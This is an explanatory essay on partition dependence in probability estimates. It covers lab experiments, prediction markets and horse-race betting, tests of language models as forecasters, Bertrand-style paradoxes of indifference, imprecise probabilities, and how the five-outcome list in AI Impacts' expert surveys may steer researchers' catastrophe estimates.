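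People may also interpret a category differently when the other categories in the list change. If a fault tree has no branch for the ignition system, a mechanic might reasonably put a worn spark plug under "other engine problems" instead of "all other problems". "All other problems" would then get too few cases, even if the mechanic judged the frequency of every fault perfectly. This probably explains some of the pruning bias, and it could affect any list with loosely worded entries. But it can't explain the results for days of the week or numerical ranges, which have exact boundaries.

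People may also feel that they ought to use every line. Someone dividing 100 car failures among seven branches might assume that each branch is there for a reason and put at least a few cases under each. This is a demand effect, in which participants respond to what they think the experimenter wants. It would make answers more even on any list where people fill in all the numbers, so it plausibly explains part of the fault tree results. But it wouldn't apply to the two Sunday questions, where people give only one number for each.

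In principle, the Sunday wording could still have given people a hint about how likely each outcome was. To rule that out, experimenters would have to tell participants the exact probabilities.

### Uncertainty about one's own belief

Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, ran such an experiment. They were interested in how sure people are of their own answers. Someone might say that a 25 percent chance of winning $15 is worth $3 to them, but not be certain that it isn't worth $2.50 or $3.20. Enke and Graeber suggest that people in this position fall back on a default answer, which in unfamiliar situations depends on the ignorance prior. In their model, the average answer is

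λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × default.

The noisier a person's thinking, the lower λ is. This gives a reason why λ might differ between people and between questions, which the log-odds formula does not explain.

To test whether the default depends on the number of categories, the researchers asked 300 people to value lotteries. In one version, a lottery might have 80 red balls that paid $20 and 20 blue balls that paid nothing. In the other version, the 20 losing balls came in nine colors. Everyone could see how many balls there were of each color, and the chance of winning was 80 percent either way. But the number of categories rose from two to ten, so the ignorance prior for red fell from 1/2 to 1/10.

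People valued the ten-color lotteries less, by an average of 10.4 percent of the prize, or about $2 for a $20 prize. People who were less sure of their valuations reacted more strongly to the extra colors. Forgotten possibilities, unclear categories and hints about the probabilities can't explain the difference. But Enke and Graeber found no reliable difference for lotteries in which people could lose money. They suggest that this may be because the answers about losses were noisier.

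The difference was also smaller than the model implies. In the lotteries with gains, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point raised valuations by only about 0.52 points. If that slope is λ, the weight on the default is 0.48, and lowering the default by 40 points should lower valuations by about 19 points, almost twice the observed change. Perhaps some people saw only two possibilities, winning and not winning, regardless of the colors, or people were insensitive to the probabilities partly for reasons unrelated to a default.

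Valuations are only indirect evidence of probability judgments, because they also reflect how much someone dislikes risk. But Enke and Graeber report a similar shift in a second set of experiments, where people saw colored balls and judged the probability that they came from a particular bag. Changing the partition moved the whole distribution of answers, although the correct answer stayed the same, and less certain answers again moved more. These results come from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. The journal version, *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), covers more than 3,000 participants and focuses on the finding that people's answers depend less on the actual probabilities when they are unsure. It describes answers as moving toward "an intermediate option" but doesn't tie that option to the number of categories.

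Uncertainty and the ignorance prior therefore explain different parts of the result. Being unsure gives people a reason to move away from their own estimate, and the partition they use determines whether they move toward 1/7 or 1/2.

### Averages and individuals

Enke and Graeber's basic model averages probabilities, while the log-odds formula averages their log-odds. The choice matters most for unlikely events. The table shows both results for the person in the earlier illustration, who has a λ of 0.6 and believes an event has a 5 percent probability.

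| Question | Ignorance prior | Log-odds formula | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way question | 50% | 14.6% | 23% |
| List of five | 20% | 8.9% | 11% |
| List of ten | 10% | 6.6% | 7% |

If λ is always 0.6, averaging probabilities means that nobody would answer a two-way question with less than 20 percent, however unlikely the event, which is hard to believe. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that the basic version misses the curved pattern in their data. They get a much better fit by letting uncertainty be lower near 0 and 1, where people said they were surer of their answers.

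People might overstate small probabilities for reasons unrelated to the list of categories. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) treats log-odds models as special cases of a more general theory with several sources of distortion. One is attraction toward whatever seemed likely beforehand, and an ignorance prior could affect answers in this way. Another is that the probability scale ends at 0 and 1, which pushes estimates near either end inward. Someone who believes an event has a 5 percent chance could therefore say 10 percent even if the categories had no influence. A single high answer is weak evidence of partition dependence, so researchers have to compare answers across different partitions.

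The models also don't easily explain why so many answers equal the ignorance prior *exactly*, as about half did on the class questions in Study 1a in 2003. Someone who combined 1/7 with a different belief would give an answer between the two. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes a similar puzzle in experiments on how people revise their beliefs. After receiving irrelevant information, some participants changed their answers to exactly 0.5, even when their first answers were far from it. Uncertainty about the right answer could explain why they moved toward 0.5, but not why they moved all the way to it.

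Perhaps the formula describes groups better than individuals. Suppose that 40 percent of people answer with the ignorance prior and the other 60 percent correctly report a belief of 5 percent. The group's averages would be 23, 11 and 7 percent, matching the last column of the table, though nobody had compromised between the two numbers. The median would be 5 percent in all three cases, so the partition's large effect on the averages would not appear in a survey that reported only medians.

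*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a model that could explain both exact and intermediate answers. In it, people estimate a probability by drawing a limited number of cases from memory or imagination and combining them with a prior assumption that all the alternatives are equally likely.

In a simplified version, a person adds one imaginary case to each category before working out the proportions. Suppose someone thinks of 20 cases, and the event happens in one of them. With two categories, the estimate is 2/22, or 9.1 percent. With ten categories, it is 2/30, or 6.7 percent. Someone who can't think of any cases has only the imaginary ones and answers 1/n, where n is the number of categories. Someone who knows of 200 cases, ten of which include the event, would say 5.4 percent with two categories and 5.2 percent with ten.

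## Do knowledge, expertise or money at stake remove the effect?

Knowledge seems to shrink the effect, but researchers have found at least some of it among people who know the subject, among experts, and among people who will lose money if they get a probability wrong. Knowledge, expertise and money at stake should all weaken the effect by raising λ, the formula's weight on belief. For example, someone who can recall 200 relevant cases has little reason to rely on an even split.

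### Learning from experience

In the experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, participants learned about the colored shapes only from the screen, so the researchers could compare each answer with a true frequency. This isn't possible for the questions about the weather and the job offer. The participants' answers fell between the true frequency and the ignorance prior, which was 1/2 for a color and 1/4 for a shape.

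If, hypothetically, black objects and triangles each made up three of every eight shapes, the correct answer would be 37.5 percent for both. A person with a λ of 0.6 would say about 42 percent for black and 32 percent for triangles.

Shapes that flash past are hard to count, so the participants were probably still unsure of the frequencies and had more reason to fall back on a default. An exact count would presumably have reduced the effect, but it might not have removed it entirely, because people in Enke and Graeber's lottery experiment reacted to extra colors even though they could see the exact number of balls.

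### Knowing the subject and knowing about probability

In Fox and Clemen's Studies 3 and 4, the bias decreased as people's knowledge of the subject increased. But leading experts in decision analysis, the discipline that uses probabilities to structure difficult choices, were still susceptible to it in Study 5.

These results fit together if knowledge of the subject and training in decision analysis help in different ways. To move away from an even split, people need facts about the subject that make some categories seem more likely than others. Decision analysts know how to turn a belief into a probability and check that a list of probabilities adds up, but if they know little about the subject, they have no more facts to go on than anyone else. Their training could help them notice that the list itself may be influencing them, but it evidently did not help enough.

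Older experiments with fault trees and diagnoses also suggest that expertise doesn't remove the effect, although some of those results probably arose because people forgot causes that weren't listed. Mechanics did better than other people but still showed the effect, and even hospital doctors gave different probabilities when the list of diagnoses was longer.

There is similar evidence about choices. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way options are grouped influences how people divide up money or spread enjoyable experiences over future periods. The influence was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart, and among people with stronger or more accessible preferences. A strong preference differs from knowledge, but it gives people something definite to act on, so the grouping matters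 less.

Knowledge also has to be relevant to the question. A professor of finance may know all 30 companies in the Dow Jones index well and still have little idea which will gain the most tomorrow. Almost anyone could sensibly give each company a probability of 1/30. The professor's advantage is knowing that 1/30 is sensible, and thinking of the other 29 companies even when the question mentions only one. So expertise could reduce the effect of wording by giving people a better partition of their own, even when it doesn't help them judge which category is more likely.

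### Money at stake

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract pays $10 when a basketball team wins 16 playoff games, a price of $6.50 implies a 65 percent probability of that event. Economists have good reason to expect such prices to be less biased than individual judgments, because traders who pay too much lose money and anyone who notices a mistake can profit from it.

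In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues looked for partition dependence in four sets of market data. Two came from experiments in which the researchers chose the partition, and two from existing markets. A summary with the same title on The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, gives many of the figures.

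In the laboratory study, 192 participants traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four ranges. One group traded a single contract covering the two lowest ranges, and another group traded a single contract covering the two highest. Each group therefore had three contracts, which together covered the same possible values.

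One of the weather events was the temperature in Münster, and each contract paid 1 if the temperature fell in its range. In one group, the contract for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius sold for an average of 0.354 and the one for 24 degrees or more for 0.496, a total of 0.850. The other group had a single contract for everything above 20 degrees and priced it at 0.707. Splitting the warm half of the scale into two contracts raised its apparent probability by about 14 percentage points.

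Across all the events, two separate contracts together cost more than the matching merged contract by an average of 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. If traders had priced all three contracts equally, the gap would have been 0.333, because the split half has an ignorance prior of 2/3 (two of the three contracts) and the merged half has one of 1/3. The average gap was about 80 percent of that size in the financial markets and about 45 percent in the weather markets.

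These effects are large. In Ding and Feldman's replication, by comparison, the gap for the Sunday question was only about a seventh of what the ignorance priors would produce. It is hard to argue from the traders' results that money removes the bias. But they don't show that money makes it worse, because the traders saw the ranges throughout, while Ding and Feldman changed only the wording of a sentence.

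Some of the gap could also arise if traders overpaid a little for every contract, perhaps because they enjoyed holding them. Two contracts would then include two overpayments and the merged contract only one, so the pair would cost more even if nobody was drawn toward equal probabilities. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialized theory might explain any one of their four studies, but argue that no alternative explains all of them.

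The experiment also left out arbitrage, one of the strongest forces that could correct prices. Someone with access to both groups' markets could have bought the merged contract for 0.707, sold the two separate ones for 0.850, and kept 0.143 whatever the temperature turned out to be. But each group traded in its own market, so a trader who suspected that a price was wrong could only bet against it and risk losing money. The results show that the partition a market offers can bias its prices. If a market offered both partitions, arbitrage should push the two prices together.

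The second experiment ran for several weeks during the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. Its 456 participants traded contracts on how many games a team would win or how many goals it would score. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, one group traded separate contracts on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games and 8 to 11 games, while another had a single contract for 4 to 11 games. Again, the two separate ranges together seemed likelier than the single one. When participants gave their own probabilities, their totals for the separate ranges exceeded those for the merged range by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football. These figures measure beliefs, not market prices, so they can't be compared directly with the gaps in the laboratory. They do suggest that following a tournament for weeks with something at stake did not remove the bias. Sonnemann's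 dissertation on the same data, *Do individual judgment biases diminish in markets?*, concludes that the bias can exist and persist in markets.

### Professional traders and racetracks

Volunteers in an experiment may not try very hard, so the other two data sets are useful even though nobody controlled the partition. One came from auctions that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs introduced in late 2002. Participants could bet on official statistics, such as the number of jobs in the American economy, shortly before their release (McCabe, 2004, *Economic Derivative Markets*). The auctions lasted one to two hours and were *pari-mutuel*, which means that the people who picked the right outcome shared a pool of all the money bet. The more money bet on an outcome, the higher its implied probability.

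Sonnemann and colleagues analyzed 153 of these markets, on four economic indicators. The prices predicted the statistics reasonably well but were distorted toward equal probabilities for all the ranges. The participants were presumably well informed and had serious money at risk, so this is perhaps the most worrying of the four results for anyone who relies on expert judgment. However, it is weaker evidence that the choice of ranges caused the distortion, because nobody offered the same traders a different set. Some buyers may have willingly overpaid for insurance against a surprising number, which would also make unlikely ranges look too likely.

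The last set of data covers 6.3 million starts in horse races from 1992 to 2001. Bettors in many countries stake too much on horses that are unlikely to win, a pattern known as the *favorite–long-shot bias*. Some of the explanations for it, such as a taste for big payouts, have nothing to do with categories. Partition dependence also predicts that bettors should overrate a long shot more in a smaller race, because the ignorance prior is 1/5 with five horses and 1/11 with eleven. For a horse with a 5 percent chance in either race, a λ of 0.6 would produce an estimate of 8.9 percent with five horses and 6.4 percent with eleven. The betting data followed this pattern.

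Bettors on horse races also get fast and frequent feedback, since they learn the result within minutes and another race soon follows. This feedback didn't remove the bias from the odds, possibly because a race shows only who won. To discover that a horse rated at 9 percent really had a 5 percent chance, a bettor would need to keep records of many similar horses, and casual bettors have little reason to do that.

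The four studies show that the effect can persist when real money is at stake. None of them compared the same question with and without money, so they can't tell us whether incentives reduce the effect.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers now use language models to make forecasts and to stand in for survey respondents. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether the models' probabilities also depend on the categories listed, by giving a model the same event in lists of different lengths and measuring a pull toward 1/n. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a large set of experiments on five other kinds of bias, including anchoring and hindsight.

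Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran the closest test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They asked for the probability of every range and every combination of ranges, 14 events in all, each in a separate session. Then they calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers.

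A profit of 0.01 for each unit staked means that at least one probability has to change by a percentage point, and none by more, to make all the answers consistent. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose answers needed corrections of about 20 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, 95 percent of answers were identical in five repeated attempts, so most of its inconsistency wasn't random noise that averaging would remove.

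This kind of inconsistency isn't necessarily partition dependence. If models treated each question as a choice between yes and no and shifted their answers toward 1/2, the probabilities for two small ranges would tend to add up to more than the probability for the combined range. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, they added up to less. The two ranges next to zero got 40 percent and 38.33 percent, a total of 78.33 percent, while the combined range got 81.67 percent. Andrews and Sarkar chose this example because it was especially inconsistent, so it doesn't show which direction is typical.

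When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This doesn't show that the list had no influence. A model that gave 25 percent to each of four ranges and 50 percent to each pair would be perfectly consistent, even if it would have given 20 percent to each range had there been five. Ding and Feldman's participants were also mostly consistent within each wording, but the wording still affected their answers.

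Other recent work gives conflicting hints about whether models favor even splits. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) examines three "decision models", which return a probability for every option on a list. When several options were correct, the models concentrated the probability on one of them instead of splitting it evenly, and even identical copies of a correct option got different probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting system, includes an instruction for its models to let the evidence pull multiple-choice answers away from "a reflexive uniform split". The instruction shows that the developers suspected a problem, but it isn't a measurement of one.

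Studies of simulated survey respondents are just as mixed. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options, and became more uniform after researchers adjusted for this. *SocioBench* (2025) compared models with real people on ten questions and found that the models' answers were mostly more concentrated on a few options, though Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that simulated answers on a scale from 0 to 100 changed when the model had to choose a multiple of ten instead of any number. It is therefore risky to assume that a model's answers won't depend on how a question presents its options. But most of these questions are about attitudes, and how a model spreads its answers over "agree" and "disagree" is weak evidence of how it would judge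 the probability of an event.

### Specialists and events without precedent

AI specialists have the kind of expertise that reduced the bias in Fox and Clemen's studies, in that they know how developers train models, what current systems can do and which safety methods have failed. That knowledge is directly relevant to forecasting which tasks a system will manage next year, and specialists soon find out whether such a forecast was right.

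Specialists can explain how AI might cause a catastrophe this century and which steps seem hardest, so they have some basis for judging some outcomes more likely than others. But they have never had feedback on such a forecast, and neither have superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on questions that have already resolved.

Specialists probably have a higher λ than the public on these questions, but a lower λ than they have on forecasts they can check. This is an inference from experiments on other subjects, and individual specialists probably differ widely. A researcher who has held a firm view for years may give the same number under any list of categories, while a colleague who finds the question baffling may follow the categories closely. The first researcher's answer would be more stable but not necessarily more accurate, since neither has been able to test their confidence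 against results.

Even weak partition dependence matters for very unlikely events. Suppose a specialist believes that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 percent and has a λ of 0.9, well above the values that Ding and Feldman's medians imply. In a two-way question, the formula gives an answer of 0.2 percent, twice the specialist's own belief. With a λ of 0.6, the answer would be about 1.6 percent, or sixteen times that belief.

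## Is it a mistake to let the categories guide the estimate?

Categories sometimes contain information, and people who are unsure of their own judgment may have good reason to rely on them. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the categories came from and what the person already knew. The calculations so far, however, treat any gap between an answer and the person's own belief as an error.

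### The case for calling it a mistake

Suppose two engineers have read the same inspection report on a dam. One gives a 10 percent probability that it will leak this year, and the other gives 20 percent. If they weigh the evidence differently, they can talk it over, and one may persuade the other. But if they differ only because one form had ten categories and the other had five, neither could defend their number by pointing to anything about the dam.

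Someone who gives both kinds of answer can also lose money for certain, like the person in the earlier example who bought a ticket on Sunday for $7 and sold it for $2. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s, treating a probability as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet.

This can happen even to people who take their own beliefs seriously and lean only a little toward an even split. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) models a person who has consistent beliefs but distorts them when reporting, weighting each entry by the belief raised to the power λ, as described earlier. In the paper's example, when λ is between 0 and 1, the person gives a lower probability to the S&P 500 stock index finishing below 7,000 if that outcome is a single entry than if it is split into several smaller ranges and their probabilities are added.

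Suppose Maria thinks the index has a 20 percent chance of finishing below 6,500, a 20 percent chance of finishing between 6,500 and 7,000, and a 60 percent chance of finishing higher. Her λ is 0.6. Given a list of two ranges, she reports 44 percent for a finish below 7,000 and 56 percent for a higher one. Given a list of three ranges, she reports about 25 percent for each of the two lower ranges and 49 percent for the top one.

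A bookmaker sells tickets that pay $100 if the index finishes in a particular range. He shows Maria the two-way list, and she buys the ticket for the top range for $56. Then he shows her the three-way list, and she buys the tickets for the two lower ranges for $25 each. She has paid $106 for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay $100, so she loses $6 wherever the index finishes. If she had used her real beliefs, she would have paid $60, $20 and $20 and broken even.

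Maria might notice the trick and refuse the last ticket, but her three probabilities would still be inconsistent. A more serious limitation is that the loss is certain only if the same person bets under both lists. If Maria buys the first ticket and her brother buys the other two, the bookmaker still makes $6, but she and her brother each have a chance of winning. Most of the experiments compared different people, so the argument about the engineers, who have the same evidence and no good reason to disagree, fits those experiments better.

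### When the list is a hint

The engineers might reply that they didn't have quite the same evidence, because they saw different forms. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to be relevant and to say about as much as is useful. Someone who brings up a possibility therefore suggests it is worth considering. People may reasonably read a questionnaire the same way and assume its author chose the categories to cover the plausible answers.

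The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues found that people seem to use response scales like this. In one study, they asked Germans how much television they watched each day. Some people saw a scale that divided up the shorter times and ended with "more than two and a half hours", while others saw one that began with "up to two and a half hours" and divided up the longer times. People who saw the second scale were more likely to report watching more than two and a half hours. Schwarz attributes this to people taking the middle of the scale to be typical and placing themselves around it.

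Letting the categories guide an estimate can be sensible. Suppose a hospital asks a patient how long she expects to stay after an operation, and the options are one, two, three, and four or more days. If she had no idea, she can learn from these options, because the hospital has seen many such operations. If the options had been one, two, three, and four or more weeks, she would be right to give a longer estimate. The rules of probability allow this, because her evidence would be different.

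Even mentioning a possibility may give a small hint about its probability. In *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance*, Smithson, Bartos and Takemura (1999) asked Australian students to imagine a bag of marbles of unknown colors and give the lowest and highest probability that the first marble drawn would be red. Of the 73 students who gave 1 as the highest, 14 gave a lowest probability above 0. Smithson and his colleagues suggest that mentioning an event makes some people reluctant to say its probability could be zero. A student could defend this reluctance by arguing that an experimenter is more likely to ask about red if the bag contains some red marbles.

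The defense fails when the author chose the categories for convenience, because they then give no evidence about which outcomes are plausible. The survey software may have allowed only five options, or the author may have copied the categories from an older questionnaire or wanted a chart that fit on one page. In an experiment, researchers assign the lists at random, so the difference between the lists gives no evidence about the answer either. Respondents usually can't tell a careful list from a careless one, so it may be reasonable for them to rely on the categories even when doing so makes their estimates worse.

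It also fails when people already have all the information the list could give them. People asked about the weather already know that a week has seven days, and participants in Enke and Graeber's lottery experiment could see exactly how many balls would win.

Even a good hint causes trouble for whoever collects the answers. If the hospital's staff ask patients how long they expect to stay, the patients may say two or three days, but they may have got this from the staff's own list. If the staff then treat the answers as independent support for their own view, they count that view twice.

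### When it helps to lean on a default

Another defense applies even if the list contains no information. People who judge a probability from a few remembered or imagined cases will often be wrong by chance. *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* describes the prior assumption in sampling models, like the one discussed earlier, as a way to make such judgments more accurate. Statisticians deliberately use a similar method called *shrinkage*, which introduces a bias but can reduce the average error by making extreme estimates less extreme.

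Suppose someone thinks of four cases and counts how many include the event. They could report the share that do, or first add one imaginary case for each category, which moves the estimate toward 1/2 with two categories and toward 1/5 with five. If the four cases are a random sample, the typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) are as follows, in percentage points.

| True probability | No default | Default of 1/2 | Default of 1/5 |
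|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| 5% | 11 | 17 | 10 |

If the true probability is 20 percent, a default of either 1/5 or 1/2 gives a better estimate than relying on four cases alone. If it is 5 percent, a default of 1/5 helps slightly, but a default of 1/2 makes the estimate considerably worse. So people who are unsure can improve their estimates by leaning on a default, but only if it is reasonably close to the truth, and 1/2 usually isn't close for rare events.

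The calculation also gives no reason to change the default when the wording changes. Someone who moved their estimate for Sunday toward 1/7 under both wordings would get the benefit of shrinkage and stay consistent. Being unsure doesn't justify moving toward 1/7 under one wording and 1/2 under the other.

For the days of the week, 1/7 is fairly clearly the better default. But when two defaults seem equally natural, a person who sensibly wants to rely on one has no good way to choose, and the question's wording may determine which one they use. Questions about AI catastrophe often have this problem, because "it happens or it doesn't" and a list of five broad outcomes both seem like reasonable ways to divide the possibilities. Philosophers have worried about it for more than a century.

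### The cube factory

The principle of insufficient reason, the rule that produces ignorance priors, has some impressive successes. Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, describes a problem set by the Comte de Buffon. If someone drops a needle onto a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart, what is the probability that it touches a line? Treating every position and angle of the needle as equally likely gives 1/π, or about 32 percent. Several experiments have since produced results that closely match this figure.

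Van Fraassen then gives an example where the principle contradicts itself. A factory makes iron cubes with sides up to 2 centimeters long. What is the probability that a cube has sides no longer than 1 centimeter? With no other information, it seems natural to treat all lengths as equally likely, which gives 1/2. But a person could just as well treat all face areas as equally likely, which gives 1/4, or all volumes, which gives 1/8.

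| Quantity | Possible values | Values for a side of 1 cm or less | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes. A questionnaire about the factory could offer two equal ranges of length or eight equal ranges of volume, and either list would cover every cube. The ignorance prior for the small cubes would be 1/2 with the first list and 1/8 with the second. Neither list is obviously the right one, unlike in the question about Sunday.

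Joseph Bertrand published a series of such paradoxes at the end of the nineteenth century. In the best known, someone tosses a stick at random onto a circle, marking out a chord, a straight line between two points on the edge. What is the probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle, whose corners lie on its edge? The chord is longer if its midpoint is less than halfway from the center to the edge. If the midpoint is equally likely to be at any distance from the center, the probability is 1/2. If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to fall anywhere on the edge, it is 1/3. If the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4.

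These paradoxes make it harder to blame people for partition dependence. A careful reasoner who applied the principle to the cubes would be partition dependent too. In the experiments, people informally follow the principle, including in cases where it has no single answer.

### Looking for the right categories

Many writers have replied that Bertrand's problems are badly posed because nobody can solve them without knowing which quantity is random. Van Fraassen objects that this reply gives up the principle of indifference altogether. The principle was supposed to supply probabilities when information is missing, so it is no use if it works only after someone has filled in that information.

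Henri Poincaré and E. T. Jaynes instead tried to find a privileged partition by looking at the symmetries of the problem. For example, if a question doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, the answer shouldn't either. For quantities that can't be negative, such as length and volume, this leads to a rule that gives two ranges the same probability if their endpoints have the same ratio, so the range from 1 to 2 is as likely as the range from 2 to 4.

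Suppose the factory's cubes have sides between 1 and 3 centimeters. The rule gives a probability of log 2 / log 3, or about 63 percent, that a side is no longer than 2 centimeters. The faces have areas between 1 and 9 square centimeters, and the rule gives a probability of log 4 / log 9, also about 63 percent, that a face is no larger than 4 square centimeters. The length and area calculations now agree, but van Fraassen points out that this works only for ranges that exclude zero, and the range in the original problem included it.

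The rule also gives two different answers in another of his examples, a glass that holds 10 cubic centimeters of wine and water, with at least 1 of each. Suppose we want the probability that at least half of it is water. The amount of wine can range from 1 to 9, and it must be 5 or less for at least half to be water, so applying the rule to wine gives log 5 / log 9, or 73 percent. Applying it to the amount of water, which must be 5 or more, gives 27 percent. The same limits apply to wine and water, so there is no reason to prefer either answer.

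*The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the matter is still undecided, because nobody has proved either that a consistent version of the indifference principle exists or that it can't. But even a proof that one exists might not help someone who has to write a questionnaire. Wolfgang Schwarz says in *Simplicity and indifference* that the tricky part is explaining which alternatives are similar enough to deserve equal probabilities. This is easy for days of the week, but for the possible results of a new technology it would require much of the knowledge that the questionnaire is meant to collect.

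Smithson (2009) points out in *How Many Alternatives?* that in many practical predictions and diagnoses, the list of possibilities is open to dispute or can't be completed. One strategy he reviews is to let a person's preferences help determine the partition. A farmer who only needs to know whether to cover the crops could divide tomorrow's weather into frost and no frost. The farmer's decision is a good reason to ask about those two categories, but it doesn't make them equally likely.

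### Giving a range instead of a number

Another reply is to accept a range of probabilities instead of asking for a single number. Someone who knows nothing about a bag of marbles could give a range from 0 to 1 for red, as in the earlier horse race example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, people have long recognized that probability theory is an idealized model of belief, and George Boole doubted in 1854 that a number could measure how strongly someone expects something.

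In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley (1996) developed this into a method for learning from evidence. He argued that conclusions from observations should not depend on the list of possible outcomes used to describe the observations, a requirement he called *representation invariance*. Many standard methods violate it. Suppose six draws from the bag have produced one red marble, and a statistician adds one imaginary draw for each color on the list. The probability that the next marble is red is then 2/8, or 25 percent, if the list has two colors, and 2/16, or 12.5 percent, if it has ten.

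Walley's method also adds imaginary draws, but their number, s, stays the same however many colors are on the list. If the event has happened n times in N draws, then

lower probability = n / (N + s),

upper probability = (n + s) / (N + s).

The lower figure is the estimate if none of the imaginary draws were red, and the upper figure is the estimate if they all were. If s is 2, the range is 0 to 100 percent before any draws, 12.5 to 37.5 percent after six draws with one red marble, and 16.6 to 16.9 percent after 600 draws with 100 red marbles. The number of colors on the list doesn't affect the range.

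The drawback is that someone has to choose s, and a larger s gives a more cautious range. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against spreading belief over the whole range from 0 to 1 when there is no evidence, partly because in certain cases it makes learning impossible. Walley's formula shows how this could happen if s had no upper limit. With an s of 1,000, for example, drawing one red marble in six gives a range of 0.1 to 99.5 percent, almost as wide as before. Fixing s at 2 avoids this, but only by ruling out in advance opinions that evidence would barely change.

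For an event that has never had a chance to occur, N is zero and the range is 0 to 100 percent. That range is consistent, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe.

### What people do when they can give a range

Some people do give such ranges without any training. In the marble study, 59 of 99 students gave a range of exactly 0 to 1 for red before the first draw. Smithson and colleagues also tested one aspect of representation invariance in three experiments. Some participants saw draws with only red and blue marbles, and others saw draws with more colors. The number of colors made no difference to their estimates for colors that had appeared or for colors that hadn't.

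But the colors came from the marbles, not from the wording of the question. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale found that ranges do follow the partition when the wording changes. One of their tasks used the question about the hottest day, this time for Canberra airport. Smithson and Blakey (2018) later reanalyzed the answers of 171 participants in *New distributions for modeling subjective lower and upper probabilities*. With the two-way wording, 30 percent gave an upper probability above 1/2 that Sunday would be hottest, compared with 18 percent with the seven-way wording. With so few people, that difference could just about be chance, but a model fitted to all the answers showed a significantly lower median with the seven-way wording.

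When people could give a range and the wording suggested the wrong partition, some widened their range to include the probabilities from both that partition and the correct one. In the case question about Sunday, this would mean a range from about 14 to 50 percent. Such a range is more honest than a single number because it shows that the person had two defaults in mind and hadn't settled on either. Smithson and Segale conclude that ranges may be better than single numbers for people who face conflicting information about the categories.

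People who collect the ranges can easily lose this advantage by reducing each one to a single number. *Weather Task with Priming and Precise and Imprecise Probabilities*, the version of the weather data in the statistics package betareg, replaces each range with its midpoint. A range from 1/7 to 1/2 becomes about 32 percent, more than twice the correct default.

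## How can a list of AI outcomes or scenarios steer the answers?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In recent rounds, each researcher has assigned probabilities to five possible outcomes for humanity and, later in the survey, answered a direct question about extinction. The researchers thus judge roughly the same catastrophe under two different partitions, although nobody designed the surveys to test partition dependence.

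### Five outcomes for humanity

The list question is about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and consider how positive or negative its "overall impact" on humanity would be "in the long run". The 2,704 respondents gave a probability for each of the five outcomes below.

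| Outcome, as worded in the survey | Ignorance prior | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 20% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 20% | 9% | 5% |

Someone who split their probability evenly among the five outcomes would give the two bad ones a total of 40 percent. The researchers gave those two a total of 27 percent on average. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey, reported a chance of about one in three for a "bad" or "extremely bad" result.

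The neutral outcome has a mean of 21 percent and a median of 20 percent, almost exactly the ignorance prior. We can't tell from these figures whether researchers had no idea and fell back on an even split. A researcher who thought hard and decided the chance was one in five would give the same answer as one who just divided 100 by five. People also like to give round numbers such as 20, and an average near 20 percent can come from people who disagree sharply.

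AI Impacts has published the anonymized responses, so anyone could count how many researchers wrote 20 on all five lines. That count would be better evidence, because few people's considered beliefs are likely to match an even split on every line. It would still leave out anyone whose answers moved only partway toward an even split.

The averages show that researchers as a group weren't simply dividing probability evenly among the outcomes, since the worst one, "extremely bad", got less than half of its even share of 20 percent. If the list did pull answers toward 20 percent, it raised the average for "extremely bad" and lowered the combined average for the two good outcomes, which was 52 percent against an even share of 40. In that case, researchers as a group were probably more optimistic than they appeared.

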